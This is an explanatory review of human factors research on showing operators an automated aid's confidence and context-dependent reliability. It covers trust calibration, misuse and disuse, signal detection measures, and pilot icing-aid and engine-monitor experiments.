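# Showing operators how confident an automated aid is and when it is likely to fail

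## What operators need to know about an aid that is sometimes wrong

An automated decision aid detects, diagnoses or recommends something while a person keeps the final decision. Examples include an engine alarm, a program that tells pilots where ice has formed on their aircraft, and an AI model that suggests an answer to a professional who will act on it. These aids make mistakes, more often in some situations than in others. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tried displaying how confident the aid is in each piece of advice and briefing operators on when and why it tends to fail.

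Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in clear conditions, which make up two-thirds of cases, and 50% of the time in poor conditions. Its average accuracy is then 80%. An operator who knows only this average will doubt the aid too much in clear conditions and follow it far too readily in poor ones, where half of its advice is wrong.

### Reliability, confidence and trust

Reliability is the share of cases in which an aid is correct. The 80% is the aid's reliability over all cases. The 95% and the 50% are its context-dependent reliability, which differs between conditions someone can identify, such as the weather, the state of a sensor or the type of case. These figures come from a track record. Operators can learn them in training and use them without a special display, if they can tell which condition they are in.

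Automation confidence is the aid's own estimate, for the present case, of how likely its output is to be correct. It can differ between two cases in the same weather, for instance because one sensor reading lies close to the boundary between two diagnoses. The estimate can also be wrong. Confidence calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of 100 cases marked 90%, about 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, the aid is overconfident, and an operator who takes the display at face value will accept many more errors than expected. (AI models can produce such figures in several ways, and some are better calibrated than others.)

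Good calibration alone does not make a display useful. The aid in the example could mark every case 80% and be perfectly calibrated over the whole run, but the operator would learn only its average accuracy. The display helps only if its figures are higher for advice that turns out right than for advice that turns out wrong.

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and in machines, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator's trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

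Lee and See add two further properties of trust that matter when an aid's reliability is uneven. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator has poor resolution if their trust barely changes between clear and poor conditions while the aid's capability changes a lot. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or mode of the automation (functional specificity) or to a particular moment (temporal specificity). The operator who knows only the 80% figure may trust the aid the right amount on average but still lack both resolution and temporal specificity. A case-by-case confidence display is mainly meant to provide both.

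An operator's trust can be well calibrated even when the aid's confidence is not. An operator who has learned that the aid is right about 70% of the time when it displays "90%" can allow for the difference and decide sensibly. An operator can also have poorly calibrated trust in an accurate display, for example by ignoring it.

Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Operators may trust an aid but not use it, because they have no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of what operators will accept or reject, and experiments that record their decisions are more useful.

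The same review sorts the information on which trust is based into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A confidence figure describes performance, while an explanation of what causes the aid's errors describes process. Researchers on automation use "transparency" to mean showing the goals, reasoning or projected outcomes behind the advice. A display may provide either this information or a confidence figure without the other.

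### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the field's terms for the two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and attribute many false alarms to designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. For a single piece of advice, misuse means following it when it is wrong, and disuse means rejecting it when it is right.

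Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Making operators more suspicious of an aid reduces misuse, but it increases disuse unless they also get better at telling when suspicion is warranted.

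### Measuring acceptance and rejection

Experimenters separate these two effects with signal detection theory, a method for analysing tasks where people must tell two kinds of case apart, here correct and incorrect advice. The table below uses invented data for three operators, who each received 80 correct and 20 incorrect pieces of advice.

| | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Incorrect advice rejected (of 20) | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d' | c |
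|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 72 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Operator 2 | 56 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Operator 3 | 72 | 14 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of incorrect advice that the operator rejects. The remaining two measures use the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of incorrect advice that the operator accepts (one minus the correct rejection rate). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

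d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For Operator 1, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d' is 1.03 and c is −0.77.

In the model behind the formulas, each piece of advice gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Correct advice seems sounder on average than incorrect advice, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The operator accepts any advice that seems sounder than some criterion. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average impressions made by correct and incorrect advice, and a value of zero means that the operator cannot tell them apart. Response bias, c, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point, where the operator favours neither answer. Under this sign convention, a negative c means that the operator leans towards agreeing with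 the aid.

Operator 2 catches six more errors than Operator 1 but also rejects sixteen more pieces of good advice. Their d' values are almost the same, so Operator 2 is simply more sceptical. Operator 3 catches fourteen errors, as many as Operator 2, while accepting as much good advice as Operator 1, and is the only one whose d' is clearly higher. Reporting only the correct rejection rate would make Operators 2 and 3 look equal.

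The distinction also matters in practice outside automation. Stanislaw and Todorov describe quality inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in bias, so remedies meant to restore their ability to see faults would fail.

In the experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants accepted more of the aid's advice, both correct and incorrect, when its stated confidence was higher. Their bias shifted towards agreeing with the aid, but the experimenters found no effect of confidence on d', a measure of how well participants could tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

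That result needs some care, because it compares advice given with higher and lower confidence. People who use a good confidence figure sensibly should lean towards agreement when it is high, so good use would shift c between the two. Any benefit appears when all the cases are combined. For example, the aid described at the start might advise on 300 cases, 200 in clear conditions and 100 in poor ones. An operator who accepts everything in clear conditions and rejects everything in poor ones shows no sensitivity within either condition. Over the whole set, however, this operator accepts 190 of 240 correct pieces of advice and rejects 50 of 60 incorrect ones, which gives a d' of about 1.8. To find out whether a display helps, experimenters need to compare operators who have it with operators who do not, over the same mix of cases.

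According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d' is free of bias only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, and they find the equal-spread assumption particularly doubtful. Testing that assumption requires graded ratings rather than plain accept-or-reject data. Also, z has no finite value for a rate of 0 or 1, and such rates are common when an aid makes few errors. The usual correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases of that kind. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a later experiment in which participants either took the aid's recommended plan or chose the alternative, uses this correction. When there are only a few aid errors per participant, the correction noticeably affects the size of d'.

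### When to accept the advice

Whether an operator should accept a piece of advice depends on how likely it is to be correct and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the advice is correct, W the cost of accepting wrong advice and G the cost of rejecting good advice. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Rejecting has an expected cost of p × G. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

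p > W / (W + G)

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, the threshold for accepting advice is a 50% chance that it is right. The threshold rises to 75% if accepting wrong advice is three times as harmful as rejecting good advice, and to 90% if it is nine times as harmful.

Confidence information can therefore improve the choice only when it moves some cases across the threshold. If W is 3 and G is 1 in the example of 300 cases, the threshold is 75%. An operator who knows only the average reliability of 80% accepts everything, including 60 errors, for a total loss of 180. An operator who knows the reliability in each condition rejects the advice in poor conditions, and so accepts 10 errors and turns down 50 good recommendations, for a total loss of 80. If W and G are both 1, each operator's loss is 60, because advice that is right half the time is then exactly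 at the threshold. And if the two conditions had reliabilities of 95% and 85%, the operator should accept the advice in both, so knowing the difference would not change the decision.

Operators usually have some evidence of their own, such as an instrument reading or the view out of a window, and the probability that counts is the one that takes this into account. Let k be how many times likelier that evidence is if the advice is correct than if it is incorrect. The operator should then accept when

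k × p / (1 − p) > W / G

where p is now the probability before the operator looks. With the same costs as before, advice at 95% deserves acceptance unless the operator's own evidence points against it by more than about six to one. Advice at 50% needs evidence in its favour of more than three to one. So a confidence figure also tells operators how much contrary or supporting evidence to ask for. The formula assumes that their evidence is independent of the aid's. If both come from the same faulty sensor, agreement between them means much less.

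Operators often have a third option, which is to check before deciding. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and adds a loss of 0.3 on the same scale. An operator who knows only the average does best to check all 300 cases, for a total loss of 90. An operator who knows the conditions does best to accept the advice in the 200 clear cases and check the 100 cases in poor conditions. This brings the total loss down to 60, including the loss from ten errors that the extra 200 checks would have caught. The reduction of 30 is small, and reading the confidence display would cancel it if each reading added a loss of as little as 0.1.

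### What happens when automation fails

The question matters because help from automation may leave people less able to cope without it. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a meta-analysis that several of them had carried out on 18 studies. A higher degree of automation (DOA) went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed and poorer situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of the current state of the system. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a higher tree falls harder.

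Others dispute that the effect carries over to complex work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, which would make laboratory results a poor guide to control rooms.

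Wickens and colleagues answer that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect. The automation, which guided crews through procedures, never failed. The crews instead had to handle a failed valve in the plant, and it would not be surprising if those with more working assistance did so at least as well. The study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. Its measure of situation awareness concerned the relative importance of plant parameters, whereas Wickens and colleagues wanted to know whether operators knew the parameters' current values. They also point out that the crews' own ratings went in the direction the effect predicts.

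The point about the valve is serious, because a plant fault that occurs while the assistance is working differs from wrong assistance. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few studies of professionals in realistic settings, and describe the matter as open. The trade-off is therefore reasonably well supported in laboratory tasks but uncertain in places such as nuclear control rooms.

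Better displays are one proposed remedy. According to slides hosted by NASA, transparency can reduce the problems that follow failures of highly automated systems. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) lists more effective reliance and more appropriate trust among the benefits designers expect. Both sources discuss transparency. The narrower argument for displaying an aid's confidence is that it could show operators which cases to examine or take over before an error does harm.

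The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that both experts and novices monitor automation less well when manual tasks compete for their attention. This casts doubt on confidence displays, since the operator who most needs the confidence figure may be too busy to read it. The review also found that imperfect aids lead people both to miss events and to act on wrong advice, and that training or instructions do not prevent this. That is a reason to doubt whether briefing operators on when an aid fails will help.

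Two tests therefore apply to every experiment on confidence displays or explanations. The first is whether operators who have the information catch more of the aid's errors than operators who do not. The second is how much good advice the information leads operators to reject and how much it adds to their monitoring workload, which is the attention, time and effort they spend checking the aid and its displays. Experimenters can estimate that workload from questionnaires, eye movements or performance on other tasks, but many measure only part of it.

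## Pilots given continually updated confidence from an icing aid

A pilot whose aircraft is picking up ice may have to decide quickly whether to believe a decision aid, and acting on a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots use such an aid better when they can see how confident it is in each diagnosis. This might matter because, in an earlier experiment in the same research programme, pilots who had the aid did worse when it was wrong than pilots who had no aid.

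### Ice on the wing and ice on the tail

Most encounters with ice in turboprop airplanes are relatively benign, according to Dow (2005), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation. The crew usually needs to do little more than switch on the ice protection and find an ice-free altitude. But a few encounters have caused stalls that led to loss of control.

A wing stalls when the air stops flowing smoothly over it and it loses much of its lift. The standard recovery is to lower the nose and add power. The tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of the aircraft, normally pushes down, which keeps the nose from dropping. If ice makes the tailplane stall, the nose pitches down, and the pilot has to pull back on the controls and retract the flaps. The two recoveries are nearly opposite. Pulling back deepens a wing stall, and lowering the nose or extending the flaps worsens a tail stall.

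Pilots have few good ways to tell which of the two they are facing. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of pilots at nine regional airlines, in which 93% of the 386 respondents said they relied mainly on looking for ice. Relatively few mentioned other clues, such as a loss of airspeed or unusual trim adjustments by the autopilot. But pilots cannot always see every surface, particularly the tailplane or anything outside at night, and they look only if they already suspect ice. The worst encounters the respondents described began suddenly and quickly degraded the aircraft's performance. The researchers sent out 6,407 surveys and only about 6% of pilots answered, so the respondents may not be typical.

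### The Smart Icing System

The survey was part of a research programme led from the University of Illinois and funded mainly by NASA. Sarter, then at Ohio State University, worked on human factors. The programme aimed to develop a Smart Icing System that would detect ice from its effects on the aircraft. In 1994 an American Eagle ATR 72 rolled out of control near Roselawn, Indiana. Its flight recorder stored 96 parameters, many of which later helped investigators find the cause, but the crew could not access them in flight.

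Existing icing sensors mostly detect the ice itself. Bragg and colleagues argue that the thickness of the ice is a poor guide to the danger, because its shape and location also matter and some of it may break off. They therefore propose using the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. A computer would compare the aircraft's speed, angle of attack and response to the controls with what they should be without ice. It would then operate the ice protection, inform the crew and, if necessary, adapt the flight controls or limit manoeuvres that could cause a stall.

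The core of the system was a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which estimated from many sensor readings how badly the ice was affecting the aircraft. Bragg and colleagues tested it in 230 simulated flights. Its error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft in only 0.31% of the moments sampled. The error was this low mainly because the simulation supplied very accurate readings of the forces at the hinges of the control surfaces, which a real aircraft might not provide.

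The simulated flights were steady and level, with ice on both the wing and the tail. They did not show that the network could tell wing ice from tail ice, which a pilot needs to know to choose a recovery. In test flights with a Twin Otter, turbulence appeared to distort some of the measurements. Simulations also suggested that certain long atmospheric waves could reduce an aircraft's performance much as ice does. Such a system would therefore be less reliable in some conditions than in others, and its designers planned a display to continually update the crew on the system's reliability.

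### What wrong advice did

Before testing that display, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) examined how pilots used the aid's advice without it. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended what to do about it. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a simulator that reproduced the way icing shakes the airframe or controls. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tail, and four had no ice. The aid's information was right 70% of the time.

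Both displays helped when they were accurate but did harm when they were inaccurate. Bragg and colleagues give stall rates of 30% for pilots without an aid, 18% for those with accurate information, and 89% for those with inaccurate information.

These figures suggest that an aid with 70% reliability was worse than none. With a stall rate of 18% when the aid was right and 89% when it was wrong, the overall rate would be about 39%, compared with 30% without the aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without it. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the approaches with right and wrong advice were otherwise equally difficult.

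Wrong advice did the most harm when it came from the command display and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the icing condition. A pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis is wrong. The command display removes that step, which saves time when the advice is right. Bragg and colleagues conclude that command displays may suit urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They prefer status displays when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time.

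Another remedy is to help pilots recognise when the aid is likely to be wrong. Bragg and colleagues listed this as a next step, to keep pilots from relying too heavily on the aid.

### The experiment with updated confidence

McGuirl and Sarter divided 30 instructor pilots into two groups of 15. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator, for a total of 840. The "fixed" group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The "updated" group received continual updates on the aid's confidence.

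*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), a dissertation on confidence displays, describes the information each group had. The fixed group knew that the aid was right 70% of the time. The updated group saw a graph of the aid's confidence for the current task and the previous four. This trend display showed pilots both the aid's current confidence and whether it had recently risen or fallen.

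The updated group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. Its pilots were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work. According to Price, the fixed group made twice as many errors on the main task. It was also more likely to follow the aid when the aid was wrong, especially when the pilots were busy. The updated group was better at rejecting wrong advice after checking an information panel.

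This result eases the worry that busy operators will not read a confidence display, since the pilots without one had more trouble under a high task load.

The updated group also estimated the aid's accuracy better, even though the fixed group knew the overall figure from the start. Perhaps the fixed group came to doubt that figure after a few memorable failures or successes, and had nothing on the display to correct that impression. Whatever the reason, telling operators an aid's average accuracy does not ensure that they keep believing it.

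All 30 pilots had the aid, so the experiment shows that the aid worked better with updated confidence than with an overall figure, but not that it worked better than no aid. That matters because the earlier stall rates suggest that an aid with 70% reliability can do more harm than good. Halving the errors might well have made the aid worth having, but confirming this would have required a third group of pilots flying without it.

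### Why a trend might prompt a reversal

Suppose the aid diagnoses ice on the tail. The pilot pulls back and retracts the flaps, but the aircraft does not recover. The diagnosis may be wrong, in which case the pilot should switch to the recovery for wing ice, or it may be right and the recovery needs more time. The aid's overall reliability of 70% applies equally to every diagnosis, so it gives the pilot no particular reason to doubt this one.

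The formula for combining an aid's advice with the operator's own evidence shows how a confidence figure for each case could change the decision. Suppose that a disappointing response is twice as likely after a wrong diagnosis as after a right one, and that switching wrongly is as bad as carrying on wrongly. A pilot who knows only the aid's average accuracy starts with a 70% chance that the diagnosis is right. A disappointing response lowers that chance to 54%, so the pilot should still carry on.

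If a pilot sees that the aid is 60% confident in this diagnosis, it is worth following at first. The same disappointing response then lowers the chance that it is right to 43%, and the pilot should switch. If the aid had been 89% confident, the chance would still be 80% after that response, and the pilot should persist. The confidence display can therefore help the pilot decide whether to switch or persist.

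The history on the display may also help. A pilot who sees that confidence is lower than on the previous four tasks has a sign that this case is unusual, and may treat the first response as provisional. Price describes the result as less anchoring, meaning that the aid's initial advice influenced the pilots less.

It is not clear, however, that the trend itself was responsible. No group saw the current confidence level without the history, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A plain figure for the present case might have prompted just as many reversals. (Later experiments have compared other formats, including numbers, bars and faces.)

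### Rejecting everything marked low

A less demanding strategy might also explain much of the benefit. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that pilots in the experiment commonly said they always disagreed with advice marked low confidence. The display marked confidence as high, variable or low, and advice was right in 89% of cases when marked high but only 25% when marked low.

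With those figures, rejecting everything marked low is a good rule, but it also rejects one correct piece of advice for every three wrong ones. The table below shows the rule's effect over 200 invented cases. For simplicity, the example leaves out the variable level and assumes only two possible diagnoses, so rejecting one means choosing the other. The aid is correct in 125 of the 140 cases it marks high and 15 of the 60 it marks low. Its overall reliability is 70%, as in the experiment.

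| Pilot's rule | Correct advice accepted (of 140) | Wrong advice rejected (of 60) | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Reject everything marked low | 125 | 45 | 170 |
| Accept low-confidence advice only if own evidence agrees | 137 | 36 | 173 |

A pilot who rejects all low-confidence advice avoids 45 errors but also rejects 15 correct diagnoses. This pilot's hit rate is 0.89 and correct rejection rate is 0.75, which gives a d' of about 1.9 even though the pilot has not examined any of the diagnoses.

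The last row assumes that the pilot has independent evidence, such as where the shaking comes from, that points to the right diagnosis 80% of the time. Checking low-confidence advice against this evidence saves 12 of the 15 correct diagnoses that the pilot would lose by rejecting all such advice. But it also leads the pilot to accept nine wrong ones, so the net gain is only three right decisions out of 200. If the evidence were right only 75% of the time, there would be no gain. So in this example, a pilot who also has to fly the aircraft would find it hard to improve on rejecting all low-confidence advice.

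The rule works so well because low-confidence advice was usually wrong, which is unusual. A sensibly designed aid recommends the likeliest diagnosis. If it is calibrated and there are two options, its confidence in that advice is never below 50%, because when one diagnosis has a 25% chance of being right, the other has a 75% chance. With three options, such as wing ice, tail ice and no ice, the minimum is about 33%.

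An aid in service would therefore probably give low-confidence advice that is right about half the time or more, and rejecting all of it would then do much more harm. If that advice were right 60% of the time, the lower level in a later experiment that found no overall benefit from showing confidence, pilots would reject three correct pieces of advice for every two wrong ones. Pilots who had learned in McGuirl and Sarter's simulator to reject all low-confidence advice could do worse with such an aid than if they accepted everything.

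It is unclear how many pilots used the rule. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* calls it a common strategy in one passage and the strategy of some participants in another. The pilots also reported it themselves, and such reports do not always match what people do. The rule alone would not explain why the updated group was more willing to reverse a response that had failed. But if the rule accounts for much of the improvement, the experiment is stronger evidence that pilots can avoid an aid's worst advice than that they can weigh different degrees of confidence.

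### When high-confidence advice is wrong

A pilot who rejects everything marked low may also accept everything marked high, and so follow the 11% of high-confidence advice that is wrong. A 2009 laboratory experiment shows how this can happen. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students search simulated radar images for an enemy target. After seeing each image for one second, the students saw the aid's confidence that a target was present (75%, 50% or 25%) and made their decision. Targets were present in 75%, 50% and 25% of the images with those ratings. On some trials the students had no aid.

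With clear images, students reported a target in about 18 of 24 images when the stated confidence was 75%, 13 at 50% and 8 at 25%. These rates were close to the stated confidence at the two higher levels and somewhat above it at 25%. The students did not follow an all-or-nothing rule like the one some pilots described.

Spain and Bliss regard the students' false alarms as a drawback of the display. When no target was present, students reported one 63% of the time when the aid showed 75% confidence and 26% of the time when it showed 25%. Without an aid, they did so 36% of the time. High confidence therefore led them to report targets they might otherwise have recognised as absent.

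The difference is less alarming in numbers of images. Only six of the 24 images marked 75% had no target, so a false-alarm rate of 63% means about four false alarms. Eighteen of the images marked 25% had no target, so a rate of 26% means about five. It also makes sense to lean towards "yes" when targets are more common. But an operator is least likely to catch the few errors at high confidence, and in an aircraft they could still have very serious consequences.

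A further problem, according to Price, is that stated confidence in this experiment always matched how often a target was present, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a mismatch. The students also received feedback after every decision, so they could have learned from experience which ratings to believe. Price considers McGuirl and Sarter's manipulation of confidence less clearly defined. Their pilots' behaviour likewise provides little evidence about what would happen with a badly calibrated aid.

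### The cost in attention

The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session. In principle, this tests monitoring workload, because pilots with the confidence display should miss more failures if reading it takes attention away from the panel.

The pilots in both groups missed every failure. Price reports that McGuirl and Sarter took this as a favourable sign that the display had not added to the burden on attention. She objects, convincingly, that because the fixed group missed every failure, the updated group could not have done worse, however much attention the display took. The experiment therefore included a possible measure of monitoring workload but produced no usable evidence about it.

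The confidence trend was a graph that pilots had to look at, so there was reason to expect some drawback. Bragg and colleagues warned that most flight decks already place heavy demands on pilots' eyes, and that more visual information about icing was likely to overload them. In one of their simulator studies, 24 pilots tried vibrating cues for the onset, location and severity of ice, with promising results. McGuirl and Sarter (2002), in *Presenting in-flight icing information*, had also compared visual and tactile cues for the icing system.

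Price adds that extra information helps most when people lack information, and may not help when they lack the attention to process what they have. In her own experiments on choosing prescription drug plans, she found no benefit from showing confidence. Both problems arise in an iced aircraft, because the pilot cannot see the tail and has little attention to spare.

A later NASA experiment did obtain a usable measure of workload for a different icing display. In *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection*, 29 pilots flew identical approaches and missed approaches with simulated ice, some with standard displays and some with added cues and alerts about the aircraft's safe limits. The cues reduced the number of potentially hazardous upsets without measurably affecting workload. However, they did not show how confident the system was. Pilots can act directly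 on a warning to stay within a limit, but when shown a confidence level they have to decide how far to believe a diagnosis, which may take more attention.

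## Operators told when an engine monitor becomes less reliable

Designers can tell operators that an aid's reliability depends on the situation, instead of displaying its confidence case by case. Operators then have to remember this and act on it while they are busy. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tested this approach with an automated engine monitor in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*. Operators who had the information caught more of the monitor's failures than people in earlier experiments who did not have it.

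Bagheri and Jamieson tried to fix a problem from those earlier experiments, in which people supervising a steady and fairly reliable monitor missed most of its failures.

### The engine gauges and two other tasks

The Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB) is a flight-like computer task that gives one person three jobs at once. In the tracking task, participants use a joystick to keep a drifting target near the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they pump fuel from supply tanks to keep the main tanks at a set level, and some pumps occasionally fail. They also watch four engine gauges for abnormal temperatures and pressures.

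Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had software take over the gauges while participants kept doing the other two tasks by hand. An earlier report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault in four seconds. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press the right key before the gauge reset itself.

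The experimenters told the 24 participants to focus on tracking and fuel, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. For half the participants, reliability was constant, at either 87.5% (two failures per block) or 56.25% (seven failures per block). For the other half, it alternated between the two every ten minutes.

Participants whose software varied in reliability detected 82% of its failures, while those whose software had constant reliability detected only 33%. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected nearly 100%, whatever the software's reliability. The failures were therefore easy to see, and the 33% rate was low because other tasks competed for attention.

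Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's theory that people form a fixed view of a device when they repeatedly encounter it in the same way. Someone whose monitor never changes in reliability may decide early that it can be left alone. In the 1992 report, the groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in every later one. The two constant groups performed about equally, although one faced more than three times as many failures as the other.

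An operator and monitor together could even correct more malfunctions when the monitor is less reliable. A monitor that alternates between the two reliability levels corrects about 72% of malfunctions by itself. If the operator catches 82% of the rest, together they correct about 95%. A monitor with a constant reliability of 87.5%, with an operator who catches 33% of its failures, reaches only about 92%. But it would be odd to make a monitor worse to keep its operator alert, and telling operators about its weaknesses might keep them just as alert without the extra failures.

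### Repeating the experiment with an eye tracker

Parasuraman and colleagues had judged where participants looked only by watching video informally, and saw no consistent difference between the groups. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment with an eye tracker and added trust ratings. Their paper appeared in conference proceedings edited by Vincenzi (2004).

They randomly assigned 24 people to four groups of six. Each person trained for ten minutes and then completed twelve ten-minute blocks, with the schedules below.

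| Group | Reliability in each block | Failures per block | Failures per person in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 87.5% | 2 | 24 |
| Constant low | 56.25% | 7 | 84 |
| Variable, high first | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 2 and 7 in turn | 54 |
| Variable, low first | 56.25% and 87.5% in turn | 7 and 2 in turn | 54 |

The constant-high group again detected failures poorly, and worse than every other group. Having fewer failures to find does not fully explain this, because in blocks where the monitor was 87.5% reliable for everyone, people whose monitor alternated between reliability levels still detected significantly more failures.

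The eye tracker, unlike the video, showed that people in the constant-high group left significantly longer gaps between looks at the gauges than people in any other group. Across the experiment, longer gaps correlated with lower detection (−0.57). This correlation is less certain than one from 189 independent observations would be, because the 189 observations came from only 24 people.

The gaps in the constant-high group grew over the first three blocks before shrinking towards those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which they expected to set in after long exposure to reliable automation. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and the constant-high group tended to have the least confidence in its own monitoring. Its members may have suspected that they were missing failures and begun to look more often.

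The eye data support this argument better than the trust ratings do. Bagheri and Jamieson put the statistical power of their trust comparison at 0.3, so the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference they had in mind. In the experiment, people who trusted the monitor more tended to leave longer gaps between looks and detect fewer failures. The results therefore do not establish whether the constant-high group trusted its monitor too much, but they show that its members looked at the gauges less often.

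The groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management. This is some evidence that those who monitored better did not neglect their other work, but with only six people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest decline. The tasks do compete, since Parasuraman and colleagues found in a companion experiment that people tracked better when software handled one of the other tasks.

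The task also provides little evidence about disuse. In the 1992 version, the response keys did not work while the software was correcting a fault, so participants could not override it when it was right. An operator who distrusted the software would mainly lose time checking gauges that were normal or that the software was already correcting.

### What the information about context changed

Bagheri and Jamieson told operators how the monitor's reliability depended on context, and compared the results with earlier experiments in which participants had no information about reliability. Detection improved significantly when the automation's reliability was constant and high, the condition in which people had previously done worst.

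Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that the operators understood the automation better and so divided their attention more efficiently, and they say the improvement "seems" to result from this change in attention. "More efficient" could mean that operators looked at the gauges more often or that they made better use of the same number of looks, so the conclusion does not establish that detection improved without more looking.

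Information about context could in principle have that effect when reliability varies. Suppose an operator looks at the gauges every 20 seconds and notices any fault that is present. Each fault lasts ten seconds, so the operator will catch about half of them, or 4.5 of the nine failures over one good block and one bad block. An operator who knows which block is which could make the same 60 looks but put 45 of them in the bad block and 15 in the good one. They would then catch about 5.75 failures, an increase of more than a quarter.

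With constant reliability, no block deserves more looks than another. The operator could still gain by spacing them better. Someone who looks twice within two seconds and then not for another 38 catches only 30% of ten-second faults, compared with 50% for someone who looks every 20 seconds. The average time between looks is 20 seconds in both cases, so this measure alone, which Bagheri and Jamieson used in their replication, would not reveal the improvement. (Researchers have other ways to measure how well people time their looks.)

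This makes the improvement under constant reliability harder to explain. If the monitor's reliability stayed at 87.5%, as in the earlier experiments, there were no less reliable periods, so knowing about them could not have helped operators decide when to look. The information may have made them expect failures and check more often, or more regularly, throughout. That would still be useful, but a simple warning that the monitor misses faults might have had the same effect.

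### Comparing an informed group with earlier groups

The larger weakness is that Bagheri and Jamieson compared the informed operators with participants from earlier experiments, rather than randomly assigning people from a single pool to receive the information or not. Any other difference between the experiments could therefore have produced some or all of the improvement.

The replication shows that this is a practical concern. In the original experiment, people whose monitor had constant low reliability detected about as few failures as those whose monitor had constant high reliability. In the replication, the low-reliability group did much better, detecting about as many failures as the people whose monitor varied in reliability. Participants in both experiments were not told how reliability depended on context, and the levels of reliability were the same. Bagheri and Jamieson think the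 procedures probably differed, because some details of the original were not readily available to them.

The experiments may have differed in their instructions. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on tracking and fuel once the software took over the gauges, whereas Bagheri and Jamieson describe all three tasks as equally important. This may not be the cause, but something other than information about context changed detection substantially between the experiments.

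The participants could also have differed, for example in their experience with video games or their willingness to concentrate for two hours, and such differences matter in small groups. If detection rates vary between individuals with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups of six is about 32 points, so an apparent gain of 25 points could easily be due to chance.

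Detection was poor in the constant-high condition in both the original experiment and the replication, so chance is less likely to explain the uninformed operators' poor performance. The repeated result also makes the informed group's improvement more convincing, but it does not show why that group did better.

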